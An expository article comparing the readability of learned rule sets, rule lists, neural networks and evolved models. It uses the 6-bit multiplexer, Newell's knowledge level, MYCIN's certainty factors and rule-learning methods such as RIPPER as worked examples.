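# How readable learned rule sets are, compared with neural networks and evolved models

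## Rules, neural networks and what it means to read a model

A machine-learning program uses examples to build a model, a procedure that takes the description of a case and returns an answer. Models differ in how they store what the program has learned. Some consist of condition-action rules, also called production rules, which have the form "if these tests hold, then do or conclude this". A person who knows the vocabulary can read each rule on its own. Other models, chiefly neural networks, are sub-symbolic, which means that their knowledge lies in many numbers or low-level parts, none of which has a stated meaning of its own. *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining* (Atzmueller, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2024) calls the knowledge in rules explicit and sub-symbolic knowledge implicit. Many researchers also call rule-based models "white boxes" and networks "black boxes".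 These labels are less reliable, because whether a person can read a model depends on its size, on how its parts combine and on what the person wants to find out.

### The 6-bit multiplexer

The 6-bit multiplexer is a small function that shows the difference. It takes six binary digits. The first two form an address, a binary number from 0 to 3, which selects one of the other four digits, the data bits, as the output. *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search* (Kovacs and Kerber, 2004) gives 101101 as an example. The address 10 means 2, and the data bits are 1101. Counting from zero, the bit in position 2 is 0, so the output is 0.

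Six digits allow 64 inputs, and a complete table of answers would have 64 rows. Rules shorten it. If # stands for "any value", eight rules suffice:

| Address | Condition for output 0 | Condition for output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 0### | 00 1### |
| 1 | 01 #0## | 01 #1## |
| 2 | 10 ##0# | 10 ##1# |
| 3 | 11 ###0 | 11 ###1 |

Each condition fixes three digits and leaves three open, so it matches 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 inputs. No input matches two conditions, since any two conditions disagree either on the address or on the selected data bit. The eight rules therefore cover all 64 inputs exactly once. Kovacs and Kerber note that no more compact description exists in this notation.

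A small neural network trained on the same 64 cases would instead contain a list of numbers. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A network with six inputs, four units in a middle layer and one output unit has 24 + 4 weights and 5 constants, 33 numbers in all.

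Those 33 numbers could, in principle, be as readable as the rules. For example, a middle unit could have weight −1 on both address digits, +1 on the first data bit, 0 on the rest and a constant of −0.5. Its sum would be positive only when the address is 00 and the first data bit is 1, which is the rule "00 1### gives 1" in another notation. Three similar units and an output unit that responds to any of the four would complete the multiplexer. But many other settings of the weights give the same 64 answers, and ordinary training does not select for the tidy one. It normally leaves every unit with some weight on all six digits, so each unit responds to a mixture of cases that has no name. A single weight on the first address digit affects a unit's sum for all 32 inputs that begin with 1.

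### Rule sets, rule lists and where rules come from

Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, describe a rule-based system as having three components: the rules, a store of facts about the current case, and an interpreter, the program that matches conditions against facts and carries out the actions. The interpreter determines whether the order of the rules matters. In a rule set it does not, so the system needs a way to combine rules when several apply at once. In a rule list, the first rule that applies determines the output. A list can be much shorter. Bacardit, Goldberg and Butz (2007), in *Improving the Performance of a Pittsburgh Learning Classifier System*, show that sixteen unordered rules for the 11-bit multiplexer, which has three address bits, can be reduced to a list of nine. The same change reduces the 6-bit version from eight rules to five. That list keeps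 the four rules that give 0 and ends with "###### gives 1", which means "otherwise, 1". Read alone, the last rule would seem to say that every input gives 1, which is false for 32 of the 64 inputs.

In the early systems, people wrote the rules. The developers of DENDRAL put a chemist's knowledge of mass spectrometry into rules, and those of MYCIN did the same for clinical medicine. Rule induction instead learns the rules from examples. For the multiplexer, the learning program receives strings of six digits with the right output for each. It isn't told which digits are the address, as *A Layered Learning Approach to Scaling in Learning Classifier Systems* (2020) points out. It has to find conditions that are neither too broad nor too narrow. "00 ####" is too broad, since half of the 16 inputs it matches have output 0 and half have output 1. "00 10##" is always right if it gives 1, but it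 covers only four inputs, while a simpler condition covers eight.

Urbanowicz, a developer of rule-learning software, gives two reasons why the multiplexer is a good test of such programs. The output depends on three bits taken together, and those three bits change from case to case. He adds that no single bit carries any information about the output, but this is true only of the address bits. A data bit of 1 raises the chance that the output is 1 from 50% to 62.5%, because that bit is the selected one in a quarter of cases. A learner that looks at one bit at a time therefore finds weak evidence that the data bits matter and none that the address bits do, even though the address bits determine which data bit is selected.

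### What evolution copies and what it builds

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidate models and scores each of them on the task. It then makes new candidates from the better ones, by copying them with random changes or by mixing the code of two parents, and repeats the cycle for many generations. In terms borrowed from biology, a candidate's genotype is the code that the algorithm copies and varies. Its phenotype is the rule set, program, network or circuit built from that code, together with its behaviour. The score depends on the phenotype.

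An evolved rule list may contain rules that have never contributed to an answer and that a human designer would have left out. In the program of Bacardit and colleagues, each genotype encodes a whole rule list. The program deletes rules that match no training example, but it stops when the list reaches a set minimum size, because spare rules can protect the useful ones from damage when two parents exchange code.

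Evolution also does not select for parts that people can read. A *learning classifier system* evolves a population of condition-action rules and scores them by how well they predict or act; XCS is a widely used one. *Discrete Dynamical Genetic Programming in XCS* (2012) replaced XCS's strings of 0, 1 and # with small Boolean networks, whose nodes switch one another on and off, and evolved them on the 6-bit multiplexer. The system solved the task, and each rule still had a condition and an action, but the researchers had to run a rule on all 64 possible inputs to analyse it. A 60-bit input would require about a billion billion runs.

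### Knowledge level and symbol level

The eight rules, the five-rule list, the table of 64 rows and an error-free network all give the same answers, so in one sense they hold the same knowledge. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, tried to define that sense in his 1980 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published as *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981). Engineers describe one computer at several levels: as electrical circuits, as logic, as a program. At the program or symbol level, the description consists of explicit expressions and the operations on them. Newell proposed a higher level, the knowledge level, at which an observer describes a system only by its knowledge, its goals and the actions it can take. He connected these with a single law, the principle of rationality, under which a system selects an action if it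 knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. He defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to a system so that its behaviour follows from this principle.

At the knowledge level, a system that has learned the multiplexer knows that the address selects the output bit, and its goal is to give the right output. This description fits all four models and lets an observer predict any model's output without examining its internals. The models differ at the symbol level, where the rule set has eight expressions, the rule list has five, and the network has none that states any part of the function. (A computer that runs the network does execute a program, but that program describes how to multiply and add, and would be the same for a network that had learned something else.) Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* used the distinction to separate programs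 that gain new knowledge, which changes their knowledge-level description, from those that only get faster at using what they had. Training a network on the multiplexer is the first kind of learning, while rewriting eight rules as five changes only the symbol level.

Newell also insisted that a symbolic expression is not knowledge on its own, because knowledge also requires the processes that use the expression. For example, if an interpreter ignores the order of the five rules, the input 000000 matches both "00 0### gives 0" and "###### gives 1", so the list no longer determines the answer even though its text is unchanged.

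Newell considered the knowledge level only an approximation. He spoke of its "radical incompleteness", meaning that entire ranges of behaviour may make sense only at a lower level. At the knowledge level, we can reliably predict that a person will find the way to his own bedroom, but not whether he will remember a telephone number he has just looked up. Errors in the lower levels can also produce behaviour that the higher level cannot explain.

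A set of rules offered as a description of a network can also match it only in part, either because the rules and the network disagree on some inputs or because the rules reproduce the network's answers but not how it computes them. Suppose a network gives the multiplexer's answer on 60 inputs and the opposite answer on the other four. The eight rules then have a fidelity of 60/64, or about 94%, where fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the model agree. Adding exceptions for the four inputs would raise this to 100%, but the longer description might no longer express anything a person would call a rule. Even perfect fidelity would only mean that the answers agree. The network may have no step that corresponds to "look up the address first", and its output before rounding may be 0.51 for one input and 0.99 for another, a difference the rules leave out.

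### Three senses of "interpretable"

A model can be called interpretable in several senses. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes three that concern how a model works. It separates these from explanations given after the fact, such as pointing to a similar case, which may inform people without showing how the model reached its answer.

The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can work out the model's output from its input by hand in reasonable time. The eight rules easily meet this standard, but not all rule sets do, and Lipton argued that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. One example comes from an experiment that Kovacs and Kerber ran for another purpose. They filled XCS with 400 random rules for the 6-bit multiplexer and switched off the evolutionary search, so that the system could only learn how much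 weight to give each rule in a vote. It still reached 100% accuracy. From the settings they report, about 30 of the 400 rules should match a typical input, and a reader would have to find them all and add up their weights to get one answer. A reader can work through the network with 33 numbers in a few minutes with a pocket calculator. There is no settled limit for reasonable time, and according to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), there is no fixed protocol for testing simulatability either. One earlier study measured how far people's estimates lay from a model's true output, while the paper's own survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

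Lipton's second sense, decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. This reverses the ranking, because each of the 400 random rules is a plain statement about some group of inputs, even if many are poor predictors, whereas the person with the calculator learns what the network's output is but very little about why. A related notion is comprehensibility, the ability of a learning program to represent what it has learned in a form that people understand. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, trace that notion to Ryszard Michalski, who wanted learning programs to produce descriptions like those of a human expert, with components that a reader can grasp as single "chunks". Decomposability also requires meaningful inputs. If the six digits are shuffled and labelled x1 to x6, each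 of the eight rules stays correct, but a reader can no longer see the idea of an address. Even an intuitive part does not always mean what it seems to. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

The third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training arrives at a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Later papers use the term differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure by which a finished model generates its output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) to an open mathematical process from input to output. On that reading, almost any network with published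 weights would qualify, since anyone can inspect its arithmetic. Lipton's definition distinguishes between more models, and it does not automatically favour rules. Researchers had often taken high accuracy on small functions as a sign that XCS was evolving good rules. The run without evolution showed that accuracy was no evidence of this, because the answers were right even though the random population contained only about a fifth of the best possible rules.

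### Why anyone wants to read a model

Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to cases where accuracy on test examples does not capture everything people care about. One reason to read a model is to check for faults that the test does not detect. For example, applicants can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which does not change their ability to repay a loan. Someone who can see which factors enter the score can anticipate this. A second reason is to correct faults, and it helps to know which part of the model produced them. People also read models to learn about the world, although a pattern in a model is an association, and only a further test can show whether it is a cause. Finally, people affected by a decision may want to hold someone to account for it. Lipton argues that this requires an explanation whose claims could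 turn out false, and a way to contest the decision if they do.

These readers differ in what they know, so Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience. Readers may also value a readable model for reasons that are harder to justify. The magazine Nautilus reports that a researcher named Malioutov offered an insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate set of rules. The company chose the rules, even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it. Its staff "could relate to [it] more", he said. This is a single anecdote from the man who built both models, and it does not show whether the insurer ever used the rules to check or correct anything. Lipton had also allowed that people may feel more at ease with a model they understand, even when the understanding serves no obvious purpose.

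## How a rule set reaches a decision and how far its rules are independent

Reading one rule shows what that rule would do on its own. The output of a whole rule set also depends on the interpreter, which selects the rules that apply, resolves conflicts between them and, in many systems, repeats this process many times.

### The match-and-act cycle

Davis and King divide the interpreter's work into recognition and action. During recognition, the interpreter compares each rule's condition with the store of facts and collects the rules whose conditions hold. If several rules apply, it needs a policy for choosing among them, called conflict resolution. It then carries out the chosen rule's action, which usually adds or changes facts, and starts again with the updated store.

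A simplified version of their example has two rules:

- Rule 1: if D and E are in the store, add B.
- Rule 2: if X is in the store, add C and D.

The store starts with E and X. In the first cycle only rule 2 applies, and the interpreter adds C and D. In the next cycle both rules apply. If the interpreter takes the rules in order, it chooses rule 1 and adds B. Rule 2 has triggered rule 1, although neither rule refers to the other. Both conditions still hold, so the interpreter would choose rule 1 again in every later cycle. To prevent this, the programmer has to add another test to the rule or change the conflict-resolution policy.

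Davis and King list five policies for choosing among rules that match. The interpreter can choose the first rule in a fixed order, the rule that matches the highest-priority fact, the most specific rule, the rule ranked highest in a separate precedence network, or the rule that was used most recently or matches the newest fact. The choice of policy can change the answer. Suppose one rule is "if it is a bird, it flies" and another is "if it is a bird and a penguin, it does not fly". An interpreter that picks the most specific rule gives the right answer for a penguin, but one that uses a fixed order may not.

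MYCIN, the medical system, runs every applicable rule instead of choosing among them, because a doctor needs to consider all the relevant evidence. It also works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it retrieves the rules that conclude something about the organism's identity. If a rule's condition depends on an unknown fact, finding that fact becomes the next goal. Davis and King thought people would find this easier to follow than a forward search with a complicated conflict-resolution policy, since it resembles the way people reason.

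### Separate rules and joint behaviour

In a conventional program, one procedure calls another by name. A programmer who adds a procedure must also add a call to it somewhere, and deleting a procedure usually cripples the program. Rules interact only through the store of facts, so a programmer can add or delete one without editing the rest. Davis and King argued from this that rules are modular. They suggested demonstrating it by removing rules one after another. Many systems would continue to behave reasonably, they said, because each remaining rule would still run only when its own condition held. They offered no measurements, but they expected expert systems, which often contain overlapping rules, to be less affected than psychological models built from as few rules as possible.

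Rule sets are considered readable because their format is restricted. A rule's condition combines simple tests, and its action is a small step described in the field's own terms, such as breaking a chemical bond in DENDRAL. A person can therefore read a rule without following loops or nested procedures.

A program can also read the rules. MYCIN has a template for each kind of test that gives the order of the test's parts. It uses these templates to split a rule's condition into clauses, check which ones it has already settled, and skip the rule if one of them is false. It uses the same method to show a user which clauses are known and unknown. A program can also search for contradictions, such as "if A and B, then C" and "if A and B, then not C", or for a rule that is redundant because a shorter one already covers it.

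Some knowledge does not fit the rule format. In 1975, MYCIN still used a single special function to infer the presence of organisms that no culture had recovered. The function worked, but the rest of the system could not inspect the knowledge inside it.

The indirect interaction that keeps rules separate also makes their joint behaviour hard to predict. Davis and King warned that, even for very simple tasks, this behaviour "may not be at all evident from a simple review of its rules". Their example was a program by Waterman that adds two digits. To add 4 and 2, a conventional procedure sets a counter to 0 and a total to 2, then adds 1 to both until the counter reaches 4 and the total is 6. Waterman's program does this with five rules. One of them creates an entry NN with the value of N if N has a value and NN has no entry yet. NN is the running total, and this rule gives it its starting value,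 but it would be hard to guess from the rule alone that it begins an addition. In the conventional procedure, the corresponding line runs once, at the start, because of its position. The rule interpreter keeps no record of position, so the rule's condition has to test for the absence of NN in every cycle.

Waterman's rules also create new rules. Without relying on the program being able to count, they derive each digit's successor from an ordered list and save it as a rule at the front of the set. Adding 4 and 2 gives the program seven more rules, six for the successors of the digits 0 to 5 and one for the answer. If the rule that creates successors came first instead of last among the original five, the program would not add at all.

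The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules, because the procedure can already count and does not learn. Davis and King acknowledged that a rule set without counting and learning could be smaller and slightly less complex. But it would still need a test such as the one for NN.

Programmers sometimes make one rule follow another by having the first add an arbitrary symbol, say A00124, that only the second tests for. This is in effect a procedure call, and Davis and King took frequent use of it as a sign that the task might not suit rules. In their view, rules suit fields with many fairly independent situations, such as clinical medicine, much better than fields with a compact unified theory or tasks with a complicated sequence of steps. Even where rules work well, it is easier to see from them what knowledge a system may contain than how it will behave, while the reverse is often true of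 conventional programs.

### First match, vote and weighted sum

Most learned classifiers avoid long chains of rules. They match the rules to a case once and output an answer, so a reader who wants to follow the decision mainly needs to understand how the matching rules combine. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, give three rules for flight delays:

- Snow rule: in winter, with snow, the chance of delay is 72%.
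- Evening rule: for departures between 17:00 and 21:00 from a large hub, it is 35%.
- Late-aircraft rule: if the aircraft's previous flight was late and it has under 40 minutes on the ground, it is 68%.

For all other flights the chance is 15%. Consider a flight that leaves a large hub at 18:30 on 20 December in snow. It matches both the snow rule and the evening rule, and its predicted chance of delay depends on how the system combines them:

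| Method | Output | What the reader also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| First match, snow rule first | 72% | The order of the rules |
| First match, evening rule first | 35% | The order of the rules |
| Vote, one per matching rule | Tie | How the system breaks ties |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 53.5% | The weights |
| Weighted sum, evening rule weighted three times as heavily | 44.25% | The weights |

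In the vote, the snow rule counts for "delayed" because its figure is above 50%, and the evening rule counts for "on time". A vote ignores how far each figure is from 50%. A weighted sum uses this information, but changing the weights can move the prediction from "probably delayed" to "probably on time" without changing the text of the rules.

Researchers disagree about which method is easiest to understand. *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) argues for first match because the decision process is completely transparent and averages of several rules are less intuitive. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (2021) points out that readers of a rule list must understand all the earlier rules to interpret the one that applied. Both are correct, since first match improves simulatability but makes a single rule from the middle of the list harder to understand.

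Many supposedly unordered rule sets also contain an order. Yang and van Leeuwen compared 16 learning methods, including their own. Six use an explicit order. Three learn rules for only one class, so their rules cannot conflict, and two take weighted averages. Another four resolve conflicts by ranking the rules on a measure such as accuracy, so a higher-ranked rule overrides a lower-ranked one wherever both apply, as in a list. This dependence may be harder to trace than in a list, because the printed rules do not show the ranking.

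### A general formula for combined rules

Schönberner, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Advances in Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning (2024 to 2026)*, give a formula that covers most systems that learn rules by evolution. For an input x and K rules, the prediction is

f(x) = Σ mₖ(x) · γₖ · fₖ(x), summed over k = 1, …, K.

The match mₖ(x) is normally 1 if rule k applies to x and 0 if it does not. The weight γₖ sets how much the rule counts, and the local model fₖ(x) is the rule's own output. Systems usually scale the weights of the matching rules to add up to 1. If the evening rule has three times the weight of the snow rule, the sum for the December flight is 1 × 0.25 × 72% + 1 × 0.75 × 35% = 44.25%. The late-aircraft rule contributes nothing because its match is 0. First match is the special case in which the earliest matching rule has weight 1 and the others have weight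 0. In a simple vote, each local model outputs a class and all matching rules have equal weight.

If each rule's match is either 0 or 1, a reader can check the conditions and ignore most of the rules. Fuzzy rule systems, which Schönberner and colleagues also cover, allow any degree of match between 0 and 1. Their conditions can use everyday words such as "small" or "large", but a value might count as "large" to a degree of 0.3, and several rules may partly apply at once. To follow the decision, a reader needs the curve that defines each word.

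The weights are harder to read. A domain expert can judge whether snow delays flights, but has no obvious way to judge whether a rule should have a weight of 0.75. Scaling also makes a rule's weight depend on which other rules match. Suppose the snow, evening and late-aircraft rules have unscaled weights of 1, 3 and 4. The evening rule counts for 3/4 of the prediction when only it and the snow rule apply, but 3/8 when all three apply.

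The local model can be a constant, such as 35%, or something much more complex. Schönberner and colleagues describe systems that use neural networks as conditions or even as whole rules. The formula does not limit this complexity. A single rule that always matches, has weight 1 and uses a large neural network as its local model also satisfies it, so a model can have the form of a rule set and still be unreadable.

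Even simple printed rules do not always determine how a system behaves. EVOTER, a system that evolves rule sets, can be set to run the first matching rule, the rule whose action has the highest coefficient, or all matching rules, so the reader needs to know which setting is in use.

### Hidden context

A rule list of three lines is enough to show how order changes the meaning of a rule:

- If A, then yes.
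- Else if B, then no.
- Else yes.

The middle line mentions only B, but the interpreter reaches it only when A is false, so its full condition is "B and not A". If someone deletes the first line, the middle line applies to every case with B, and cases with both A and B change from "yes" to "no" even though the middle line itself is unchanged. Davis and King describe this dependence as implicit context.

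A rule's hidden conditions grow with the number of rules before it. If the snow rule comes first, the evening rule means "an evening departure from a large hub, but not in winter snow". The tenth rule in a list applies only if the nine rules before it fail. If each of those has three tests, it can fail in three ways, and writing out the full context of the tenth rule could take up to 3⁹, or 19,683, combinations.

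Removing the order from a rule list can make it simpler. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) compares a list with an equivalent unordered set, in which the condition for one class is just "x₁ or x₂". But removing the order can also make a model longer. For the 6-bit multiplexer, the five-rule list is shorter than the unordered version, though its rules depend on each other.

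In an unordered set, a rule's effect can still depend on other rules if they can disagree with it. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call two rules a negative overlap if they have different outputs and some possible input matches both. If a matching rule has no negative overlap, its condition guarantees the output, so it can serve as the explanation. Otherwise, a person must also check whether the other rule could change the result. For rule lists, the general task is to find a set of facts that guarantees the output and contains nothing superfluous. Siala and colleagues cite a proof that this is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large list.

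They then tested rules from two widely used programs. Among pairs of rules with different outputs, about 50% overlapped in rule sets from Orange and 99% in rule ensembles from Boomer. These figures count every logically possible overlap, even if no such case occurs. For example, "age over 60 gives yes" and "income under 20,000 gives no" overlap even if the data contain no one over 60 with an income under 20,000. Boomer combines many rules on purpose, because its learning method, boosting, builds an accurate model from many weak rules. Its high overlap is therefore expected, and it means that a single Boomer rule rarely settles an answer.

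Yang and van Leeuwen propose a way to preserve each rule's printed meaning. If a flight matches two rules, their model outputs the share of delays among all training flights that match either rule. Suppose 100 training flights match the snow rule, 300 match the evening rule, and none match both. The model predicts (72 + 105) / 400 = 44.25% for the December flight. This equals the weighted sum with weights of 1 and 3, but the weights now have a clear meaning because they are proportional to the numbers of flights. The model also fits the training data worse when overlapping rules have different probabilities, so the learner tends to choose overlapping rules with similar probabilities. Any one of them then approximates the prediction fairly well.

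The drawback is that two matching rules do not count as stronger evidence than one. If snow and evening traffic together cause more delays than either does alone, the pooled share does not reflect this. Yang and van Leeuwen considered using only the flights that match both rules, but rejected the idea partly because there are often too few such flights for a reliable estimate.

### Syntactic and semantic modularity

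A doctor who sees two symptoms of the same disease is usually more confident in the diagnosis than after seeing one, and early expert systems were meant to reproduce this. In MYCIN, each rule "if E, then H" had a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that represents how much the evidence E should raise (if positive) or lower (if negative) belief in the hypothesis H. A factor of 0.8 therefore does not mean that H has a probability of 80%.

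Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, which first appeared in 1987, examined whether such rules are really independent. They quoted Davis and King's account of modularity and argued that it mixed two properties. Rules have syntactic modularity if a person can add or delete one without rewriting the text of any other. They have semantic modularity if a person can add or delete one without changing whether the others are correct. MYCIN's rules have the first property by design. The second requires that

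CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, nothing known),

where CF is the certainty factor and e is whatever evidence the system had before it learned E. MYCIN stores one number for each rule, so it assumes that this equation always holds.

To find out when it does hold, Heckerman and Horvitz related certainty factors to the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis H is true divided by its probability if H is false, both given what is already known. One suitable conversion is CF = 1 − 1/λ when λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 when λ is less than 1. The certainty factor is then 0 when the evidence is equally probable either way (λ = 1), and 1 when the evidence is impossible unless H is true (λ is infinite).

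When several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis, a fixed factor is correct only if

p(E | H, e) = p(E | H) and p(E | not H, e) = p(E | not H).

This condition is called conditional independence. Once we know whether H is true, the earlier evidence must tell us nothing more about E.

Heckerman and Horvitz showed how easily it fails with three urns. Urn 1 contains one white and one black ball, urn 2 contains only white balls, and urn 3 only black ones. Someone receives one of the urns at random and draws balls from it, putting each ball back before the next draw. The hypothesis is that the person has urn 1. A companion paper, Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, tells the same story with jars of jelly beans and adds the case in the last row:

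| Draw before the black ball | Chance of black from urn 1 | Chance of black if it is not urn 1 | λ | Certainty factor for urn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| White | 1/2 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Black | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −0.5 |

Before any draw, "not urn 1" means urn 2 or urn 3 with equal probability, so black is as likely as white, and drawing a black ball leaves belief in urn 1 unchanged. A white ball rules out urn 3. If a black ball follows, it also rules out urn 2, so the urn must be urn 1. The rule "if black, then urn 1" would therefore need three different certainty factors, depending on the earlier draws. A system that stored only the first-draw value would use a factor of 0 for black and, by symmetry, 0 for white. After one ball of each colour, it would still give urn 1 a probability of one in three instead of one.

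With only two urns and draws with replacement, the problem disappears. It arises with three because "not urn 1" then covers two possibilities, and each draw changes their relative probabilities. Heckerman and Horvitz cite a general result that when exactly one of three or more hypotheses is true, the required independence cannot hold if more than one piece of evidence changes belief. Medical diagnosis usually involves more than two candidate diseases.

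In their other example, one piece of evidence has two possible causes. Mr Holmes's neighbour phones to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. He then hears on the radio of an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm. In their illustration, the phone call supports burglary with a factor of 0.8 if the radio has not announced an earthquake, but only 0.1 if it has. Rules can represent this if someone writes one for almost every combination of observations. But the number of rules then grows exponentially with the number of observations, and the rules no longer show the causal reasoning behind them.

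The argument also applies to many weighted sums. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014), a paper from 1986, traces the idea of adding up evidence to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who in 1878 proposed the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as a "weight of evidence". These logarithms add up correctly if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, but otherwise the sum can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 10%, and a fever is nine times as likely with the disease as without it. The fever raises the probability of disease to 50%. If one rule uses the thermometer reading and another uses a nurse's note of the same reading, adding both weights raises the probability to 90%.

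A learning program can avoid this by fitting all the weights together, for example by splitting one weight between the two rules. The total is then right, but each weight is right only while the other rule stays in the set.

Horvitz and Heckerman also found that MYCIN's original definition of the certainty factor could give different factors to equally strong findings, because it measured the rise in probability as a share of the greatest possible rise. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 1%, and two independent findings are each 99 times as likely with the disease as without it. The first finding raises the probability to 50%, which gives a factor of about 0.5. The second raises it from 50% to 99%, which gives 0.98. Horvitz and Heckerman also report that MYCIN's builders ended up asking experts how probable a hypothesis was, instead of how much the evidence should change belief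 in it. A reader of a MYCIN rule could easily make the same mistake.

According to Heckerman and Horvitz, MYCIN's developers, Buchanan and Shortliffe, acknowledged in their book on the project that many of its rules lacked what the two critics called semantic modularity. Horvitz and Heckerman add that assuming modularity was tempting because it makes rules easier to collect from experts, explain and maintain. Their argument shows that a fixed number per rule is usually wrong, but neither they nor MYCIN's developers, as cited there, say how often this led to a wrong final answer. Certainty factors are still in use. Schönberner and colleagues describe ACRES, a recent program that learns rules from data and estimates a factor for each.

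### Which rules escape the argument

Heckerman and Horvitz exempted categorical rules, which have no degrees of certainty. Their example is "if A and B are parallel lines, then A and B do not intersect". Once the lines are known to be parallel, no further fact can weaken the conclusion. Other rules make no difference either, unless one contradicts the conclusion. The exemption assumes monotonic logic, in which new information never overturns a proved conclusion.

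The eight unordered rules for the 6-bit multiplexer are semantically modular. If someone deletes "00 0### gives 0", the other seven are still correct, and the set has no answer for eight inputs. The five-rule list is not semantically modular, even though it contains no probabilities. If someone deletes the same rule there, the default "###### gives 1" applies to those eight inputs and gives the wrong answer for all of them. To be semantically modular, rules must therefore be certain and also have conditions that are complete as written, without relying on an order or a default.

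Heckerman and Horvitz proposed representing uncertain knowledge with influence diagrams and the closely related belief networks, now usually called Bayesian networks, which are different from neural networks. Each node is a quantity with a meaning, such as whether the alarm sounded, and an arrow from one node to another means the first may affect the probabilities of the second. Each node has a table of probabilities. In Mr Holmes's case, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm. The alarm's table gives its chance of sounding for each of the four combinations of the two causes, so an earthquake can explain the alarm without a special rule.

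A missing arrow means that independence is assumed. There is no arrow from burglary to the phone call, because a burglary makes a call more likely only by setting off the alarm. If Mr Holmes suspected that his neighbour was the burglar, he would have to add that arrow. MYCIN's format imposes independence on every rule, whereas with arrows an expert decides case by case whether to assume it, and a reader can see each decision.

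This gives a weaker, local kind of modularity. Suppose Mr Holmes remembers that it is April Fools' Day and that his neighbour has a reason to play a trick on him. He adds a node for April Fools' Day with an arrow to the phone call, and then has to revise only the table for the phone call. In the version with a rule for each combination, the same fact doubles the number of rules. In a belief network, a node's table also generally grows exponentially with the number of arrows that enter it, but the growth stays within that node, and the diagram shows which other tables a change can affect.

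## How rules are learned from data and what keeps them short

The eight rules for the 6-bit multiplexer are easy to check once written down, but a learning program has to find them. Each of a condition's six digits can be 0, 1 or #, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible conditions and 2⁷²⁹ possible sets of them, which is far too many sets to try. Some programs therefore build a set one rule at a time. Others first narrow down the conditions and then search for the best combination.

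### Growing one rule at a time

The oldest approach is sequential covering, also called separate-and-conquer. The program learns one rule, removes the training examples the rule covers, and learns the next rule from the rest. It continues until no examples are left or a stopping criterion applies. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) traces the method from Michalski's AQ, through CN2 (1989), which added ideas from decision-tree learning, to Cohen's RIPPER (1995). The paper describes RIPPER as still the state of the art.

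To learn a single rule, the program starts with an empty condition, which matches every example, and adds one test at a time. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the test that looks best at each step and does not go back. As *Processing the structure of documents* (2022) describes, RIPPER ranks the tests with a measure from Quinlan's FOIL program:

gain = p₁ × [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))]

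Positive examples are those with the output the rule should predict. The rule covers p₀ positive and n₀ negative examples before the new test, and p₁ and n₁ after it. The bracket measures how much the test raises the share of positives, and multiplying by p₁ favours tests that keep many positives. According to *A Voting Approach for Explainable Classification with Rule Learning* (2023), FOIL's performance depends on the choice of measure.

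Suppose the program has all 64 inputs and looks for rules that predict an output of 1. The empty condition covers 32 positives and 32 negatives. Adding the condition "first data bit is 1" leaves 32 inputs. As before, 62.5% of these have output 1, so the rule now covers 20 positives and 12 negatives. The gain is 20 × (−0.68 + 1), or about 6.4. Testing either address bit instead leaves 16 positives and 16 negatives, so the gain is zero.

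| Rule so far | Test added | Positives | Negatives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ## #### | First data bit is 1 | 20 | 12 | 6.4 |
| ## #### | Either address bit, 0 or 1 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| ## 1### | First address bit is 0 | 12 | 4 | 3.2 |
| ## 1### | Second data bit is 1 | 12 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 0# 1### | Second address bit is 0 | 8 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0# 1### | Second data bit is 1 | 8 | 0 | 3.3 |

At the second step, five tests tie with the same gain, one for each of the two address bits and the three remaining data bits. Something other than the data, such as the order of the columns, has to break the tie. If the program picks the first address bit, it meets another tie and ends with either "00 1###" or "0# 11##". Both rules are always right and cover eight inputs each.

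### Several correct readings of the same data

A correct rule is maximally general if dropping any one of its tests would make it wrong for some input. The multiplexer has 18 such rules, nine for each output. For output 1, four rules test both address bits and one data bit, like "00 1###". Another four leave one address bit untested and test both data bits that the address could select, like "0# 11##". The ninth, "## 1111", tests only the four data bits.

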